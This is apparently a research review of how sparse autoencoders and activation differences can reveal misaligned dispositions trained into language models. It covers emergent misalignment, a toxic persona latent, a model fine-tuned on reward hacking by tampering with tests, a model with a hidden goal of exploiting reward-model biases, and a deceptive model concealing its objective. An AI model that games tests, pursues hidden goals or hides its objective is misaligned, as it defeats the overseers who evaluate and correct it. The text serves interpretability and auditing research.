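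An SAE can therefore expose a disposition that affects a model's behaviour across many prompts. But this SAE learned the latent from text in which toxic characters are uncommon. The latent is barely active on ordinary instructions and strongly active on prompts that tell the model to play a lawless character (its peak activation distinguishes the two with an AUC of 0.96). Fine-tuning then made the latent more active in conversations where nobody had asked for such a character.

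It is less clear how continuously the toxic persona latent is active within a reply, because averaging over tokens hides where it activates. Wang and colleagues observe that many of the ten latents represent properties shared by long stretches of a document, and that the tokens activating them have no obvious connection to the concept. The toxic persona latent often peaks on words other than those most revealing of the persona. We would expect this from a lasting state, but a state that reappears at scattered positions could look the same.

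The disposition is also split across several latents. Six of the other nine concern sarcasm or related tones, such as scathing reviews. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a satire latent did increase factual errors. No fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviours matched the effect of any single latent. An auditor who found only the toxic persona latent would learn something important about these models but could not fully predict their behaviour.

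Wang and colleagues think that the models learned these characters in pre-training and that fine-tuning amplified them, because a bad character makes bad advice more likely. In support of this, adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it better at predicting the wrong answers in the training data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to represent characters. Its behavioural evidence is that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave ratings clustered near the top of the scale, unlike base models role-playing toxic characters. If this account is right, the latent may control the bad behaviour without representing a coherent persona.

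### When behaviour still looks normal

The toxic persona latent sometimes became more active before the model's behaviour changed. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was incorrect, but the latent's activation had already increased substantially when only 5% was incorrect.

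They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of reward hacking, in which a programmer passes a test by tampering with it instead of solving the problem. The fine-tuned model scored zero on the main test of misalignment but became more deceptive in other tests. The toxic persona latent was more active in this model than in a comparison model trained on honest solutions.

In a third case, the researchers retrained a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, this time using correct health advice. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.5%, but the latent's activation did not return to its original level. These results suggest that latents can reveal a disposition that ordinary testing misses, although the researchers knew in each case which latent to watch.

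The toxic persona latent does not detect every kind of bad behaviour. It was not very active in some models fine-tuned on human-written answers, even though the grader counted some of their answers as misaligned. Those answers were less malicious and often bordered on incoherence, so Wang and colleagues think they had a different cause.

### Replication in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using public SAEs on four open models, the largest being Google's Gemma 3 27B. For each model and each of three subjects (medicine, law and security), they fine-tuned one copy on 5,400 subtly harmful answers and another on good answers to questions from the same subject. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies to 17% to 35% of test questions, compared with at most 0.4% for the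 copies trained on good answers.

They compared the two fine-tuned copies with each other instead of comparing one with the original, which removed changes that any medical or legal training would cause. Most of the 200 latents that increased most still had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like individual tokens or the structure of a conversation. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all four models, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

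From these, the researchers picked about 30 candidates per model by their labels, and a fifth of them caused misalignment when used for steering. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B, for a harmful jailbreak persona, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for the most effective fine-tuning. This latent belongs to a Gemma Scope 2 SAE, which was trained with a penalty on frequently active latents. The penalty evidently did not remove it, probably because the persona is rare in ordinary text.

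The size of a latent's increase did not predict how well it worked for steering. The labels did help, since 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200 almost never caused coherent misalignment. The selection therefore depended on the researchers knowing to look for something harmful. An auditor looking for an unexpected disposition, such as a preference for one company's products, would not know which of the 200 labels mattered.

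*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) used attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular output. Attribution could find a latent that matters a lot even though its average activation hardly changed.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also describes several latents that became less active. They relate to answering questions or giving advice, and increasing them restores good behaviour. Many have only a limited ability to cause misalignment in a healthy model, so they seem to protect against it rather than cause it. Dictionaries can therefore contain latents for parts of the default Assistant, and an auditor could overlook these by examining only the latents that had become more active.

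Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful latents. Fine-tuning on these documents, which described villains, domination and harmful agents, did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. So the texts that most activate a latent are a poor guide to which training data would instil the disposition.

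### What subtraction reveals

Comparing two models can expose a constant offset that would be invisible in either one alone. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation and changes nothing else. The original model's activations are c + s_t, where c is an offset that was already there and s_t varies from token to token. The fine-tuned model's activations are c + δ + s_t, so subtracting the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's leaves δ.

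An SAE trained on the fine-tuned model could absorb δ into its decoder bias along with c. Wang and colleagues used an SAE trained before the fine-tuning, so anything the fine-tuning added had to change the latents or end up in the reconstruction error.

Running both models on the same prompts also cancels much of the noise. In an earlier example, a weak disposition raised the share of tokens on which a latent was active from 2.3% to 3.6%. Over 44 prompts of 100 tokens each, the number of active tokens would rise from about 100 to 158. If the noise in the two models were independent, this increase would be 3.7 standard deviations, and about 250 of 2.1 million such latents would show an increase that large by chance. If the noise were identical in both models, latents that δ did not affect would not change, so the increase would stand out.

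The comparison still misses an offset that is too weak to change any latent, because the SAE leaves it in the reconstruction error. The plain difference between the average activations has no threshold, so it would include the offset.

The method's drawback is that it needs a reference model without the disposition. A developer usually has earlier checkpoints, but an outside auditor may not. If both models share the disposition, the subtraction removes it. The choice of reference also matters because subtracting a base model from a finished chatbot leaves differences in format, tone, refusals and much else mixed with any hidden goal.

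### Traces on unrelated text

In some fine-tuned models, the activation difference is so nearly constant that it appears even on text unrelated to the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned from seven others with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six had emergent misalignment, six were trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

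The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, without using an SAE. They used a technique called Patchscope to read the average difference, inserting it into an artificial prompt and recording which words the model then predicted. They also used the difference to steer the fine-tuned model. In the cat-loving model, "cat" was among the top predicted words, and steering turned a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist into one about cat coffee.

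The researchers then gave this information to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had broadly identified the training objective.

| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
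| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

This is the best direct evidence that training can leave something close to a constant offset. The offset is not perfectly constant, since later positions within the first 128 tokens generally carried less information, though they still carried some. It also seems to reflect mostly the subject of the training data, so a persistent signal for "finance" does not show whether the model gives sound financial advice. For the models with emergent misalignment, the agent could recognise the bad training data or odd behaviour from the differences alone in three of six cases.

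Minder and colleagues suspect that the offset is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the offset and replaced it with the original model's component. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting unrelated text. The third model's result was harder to interpret because replacing its activations along almost any direction did some harm.

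If overfitting is the cause, adding unrelated text to the training data should shrink the offset, and it did. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The models still learned the false facts to some extent, but less firmly, especially Llama. A model can therefore retain what it was taught without a readable trace in its average activations on unrelated text.

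### A fixed direction with varying strength

Some fine-tuning methods are mathematically close to adding a steering vector. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a small correction. In the simplest version, which has rank 1, the correction consists of two vectors a and b, and a layer's output for an input x becomes

Wx + b(a·x).

A rank-1 adapter adds the same direction b on every token, scaled by a·x, which can vary from token to token. If a·x is always about 2, the adapter adds a nearly constant offset of about 2b. If a·x is zero on most tokens and 5 on a few, it adds 5b on those few tokens and nothing on the rest.

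Soligo, Turner and colleagues explain in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that such an adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. They also computed a misalignment direction by taking a misaligned model's average activation on misaligned responses and subtracting its average activation on aligned ones. They computed this direction from a single model with 14 billion parameters, but using it reduced misalignment in versions fine-tuned on other data and with larger adapters.

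The adapter's own direction is surprisingly different from the misalignment direction, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04, according to Soligo and colleagues. The model's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a similarity of about 0.014, so the overlap is small but probably real. The researchers found evidence that the two directions share a component related to misalignment and have similar effects on later layers. A vector added in one layer can thus lead the model to compute a quite different vector in a later layer, and an SAE on a single layer might capture only one of them.

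A follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, helps explain why different datasets lead to the same direction. The researchers could train a model to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise only by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour in other fields. General misalignment achieved a lower loss on the training data and was more stable. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found a similar convergence in the weights, where fine-tuning on different tasks produced changes with high cosine similarity to one another.

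The geometry of superposition may also contribute. Vetter and colleagues report that Minegishi and colleagues found fine-tuning data more likely to cause emergent misalignment when its features point in directions close to those of toxic features. Interference between the overlapping directions would have this effect.

If many kinds of training converge on one direction, an SAE has a good chance of including it, unless the direction is so steadily active that the decoder bias absorbs it.

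### A hidden goal in every conversation

The clearest measurement of a lasting goal comes from the model Anthropic built for its auditing exercise. Its training documents included an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the study, reward models favour odd things, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then also exploited biases from the study that training had never rewarded, which suggests it had acquired a general goal of pleasing reward models.

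Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) examines this model using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. The transcoder was trained only on pre-training data, which included the documents about the biases but no conversations between a user and an assistant. One feature was active almost exclusively on text about the invented study.

This feature was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tested, whatever the user had asked. When they presented the same questions as plain text, without the conversation format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about Paris. Five other features related to the biases were active in between 19% and 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the plain texts.

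Suppressing the features also changed what the model wrote. One of the biases was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and suppression lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the model had often told the user to call emergency services (42% of samples) or to vote (56%). Suppression reduced these rates to 6% and zero, respectively.

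This goal was therefore represented in every conversation, even those where it had no obvious use. The researchers think training tied the idea of reward-model biases to the Assistant character, because the features receive input from other features that respond to the conversational format. The researchers counted conversations rather than tokens, so the result doesn't show that the features stay active throughout a long reply.

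The dictionary's training data probably made a large difference. The biases are a rare subject in pre-training text, so the transcoder could learn an ordinary, easy-to-label sparse feature for them. A dictionary trained only on conversations might instead have absorbed them into its bias term. A dictionary from before the disposition became common can therefore be more useful than one adapted to the finished chatbot.

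The invented study also helped the researchers because it described the biases in words, so they could recognise the feature from the documents that activated it. A goal learned through trial and error, without any text describing it, might have no feature that is so easy to label.

The bias features contributed only weakly, however, when the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. Most of the effect came from ordinary cooking features with direct connections to the word "chocolate". Training had directly rewarded recommending chocolate, and much of this habit seems to have been stored in the weights, where a search for a persistent goal feature would not find it. Suppressing the bias features did change the answer to "vegetables", so the goal had some influence.

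Wang and colleagues note that some teams in the original auditing exercise used SAEs to identify the unknown behaviour and trace it to the training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model for other researchers to study, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small independent study of an open deceptive model, compared replies in which the model hid its objective with replies in which it admitted it. It found 43 latents whose activations differed, after a strict correction for the number of latents tested. The difference appeared when the author averaged over the assistant's replies alone, but not over whole conversations. A comparison with the base model suggested that training had created some of the differences, while others reflected existing patterns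 of language.

The study compares two kinds of reply from the same model, so anything equally present in both cancels out. This can find latents for concealment, but it would miss the objective itself if the model represents it equally when hiding it and when confessing it. Comparing the model with one that lacks the objective would avoid this problem.

### SAEs and simpler methods

The simplest alternative to an SAE is a difference of means, the calculation used to find persona vectors. Wang and colleagues write that earlier studies comparing the two for steering had mixed results. Methods that combine several latents seemed to do best, and more recent work suggested that better-chosen SAE latents could compete with supervised methods. In their own project, they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods, but they do not report a controlled comparison.

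Persona vectors and probes need examples of the trait, but SAEs do not, so a fair comparison has to account for what the researcher knows at the start.

| Method | What it requires | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or difference of means between responses | Examples with and without the trait | A direction for that trait |
| Difference of means between models | A reference model | A direction that combines everything that changed |
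| Latents compared between models | A reference model and a dictionary | A ranked list of labelled latents |
| Latents in one model | A dictionary | A list of active latents, without a ranking by relevance |

Unknown traits can also be found without SAEs. Minder and colleagues discovered training objectives without labelled examples, using only a difference of means between models. An SAE's dictionary has the advantage of breaking that difference into parts. A single vector that combined medicine, sarcasm and reduced empathy would be hard to interpret, but a dictionary could list them separately.

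Wang and colleagues tested how much their result depended on knowing the trait. They re-ranked the latents by how much their activation increased on examples from the fine-tuning data, instead of on the 44 prompts designed to elicit bad behaviour. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. Somebody reading those 100 labels might have noticed the pattern. But two of the ten important latents were no longer in the top 1,000, and the researchers had still used the prompts to identify which latents caused misalignment.

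The several ways to decompose a difference vector with an SAE are not equivalent. The most obvious is to run the vector through the encoder, but encoders are trained on complete activations, which include the usual offset. Many encoders first subtract the decoder bias, and if the bias is longer than the vector, the result mostly reflects the bias. Latents also can't be negative, so if a persona combines more sarcasm with less empathy, the encoder can return a latent for sarcasm but can't show the drop in empathy as a negative value on an empathy latent.

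Wang and colleagues avoided these problems by encoding both sets of activations first and then subtracting the latents, which allows a latent for empathy to show a decrease. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, instead projected the difference of means directly onto the SAE's directions. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on harmful data, such as bad medical advice, and found latents for villains and gaslighting that increased in the misaligned models.

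A projection can be positive or negative and has no threshold, but it includes chance overlaps. With about 131,000 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the best match to any given vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07, so only values well above this are informative. If several latents have similar directions, they will all match the vector to a similar degree, and the projection alone does not show which of them the model activates.

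The two approaches partly agreed. Arditi and Chen also reported three of the four Llama latents, and one of the Qwen latents, that Vetter and colleagues found to cause misalignment. This shows that more than one selection method can find these latents, but a different SAE might not contain them, since both groups used the same SAEs.

### Would the same methods find natural dispositions?

Researchers deliberately trained all of these traits into the models, which may have made them easier to find. Emergent misalignment amplifies characters that a model has probably already learned from fiction and the web, and in the Oxford study the hidden goal came from documents the researchers supplied. Wang and colleagues describe their audit as relatively straightforward. They knew the bad behaviour in advance and could elicit it easily, and the fine-tuning was so brief that an SAE trained before it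 still worked on the fine-tuned model.

They suggest that longer training might require crosscoders, which are dictionaries learned jointly from the activations of two models. A crosscoder can include latents that only the later model uses, whereas an SAE trained on the earlier model can describe a new feature only in terms of old ones. The drawback is that the dictionary is then trained on a model with the disposition.

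Results from Minder and colleagues strengthen the objection. They found that ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and aims, left little or no detectable trace on unrelated text. Training on a somewhat broader specialised field left weaker traces than the narrow examples did. The strongest constant offsets may therefore occur only in the kind of model that researchers build for tests. The narrow training was detectable even in comparisons with the base model, which also include all the changes from chat training. This suggests that the traces of narrow training were disproportionately strong.

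Two results are less likely to be products of narrow data. The toxic persona latent became more active even when 95% of the training examples were correct, and also in the reward-hacking model, which had learned a shortcut that real training sometimes rewards. But both tests measured a latent that the researchers had already identified in obviously misaligned models.

The Anthropic researchers say that even their more detailed method can succeed through luck, and that it would very probably miss some computations that matter for safety. If it found no problem in a model, they would regard this as only slight evidence that the model was safe.
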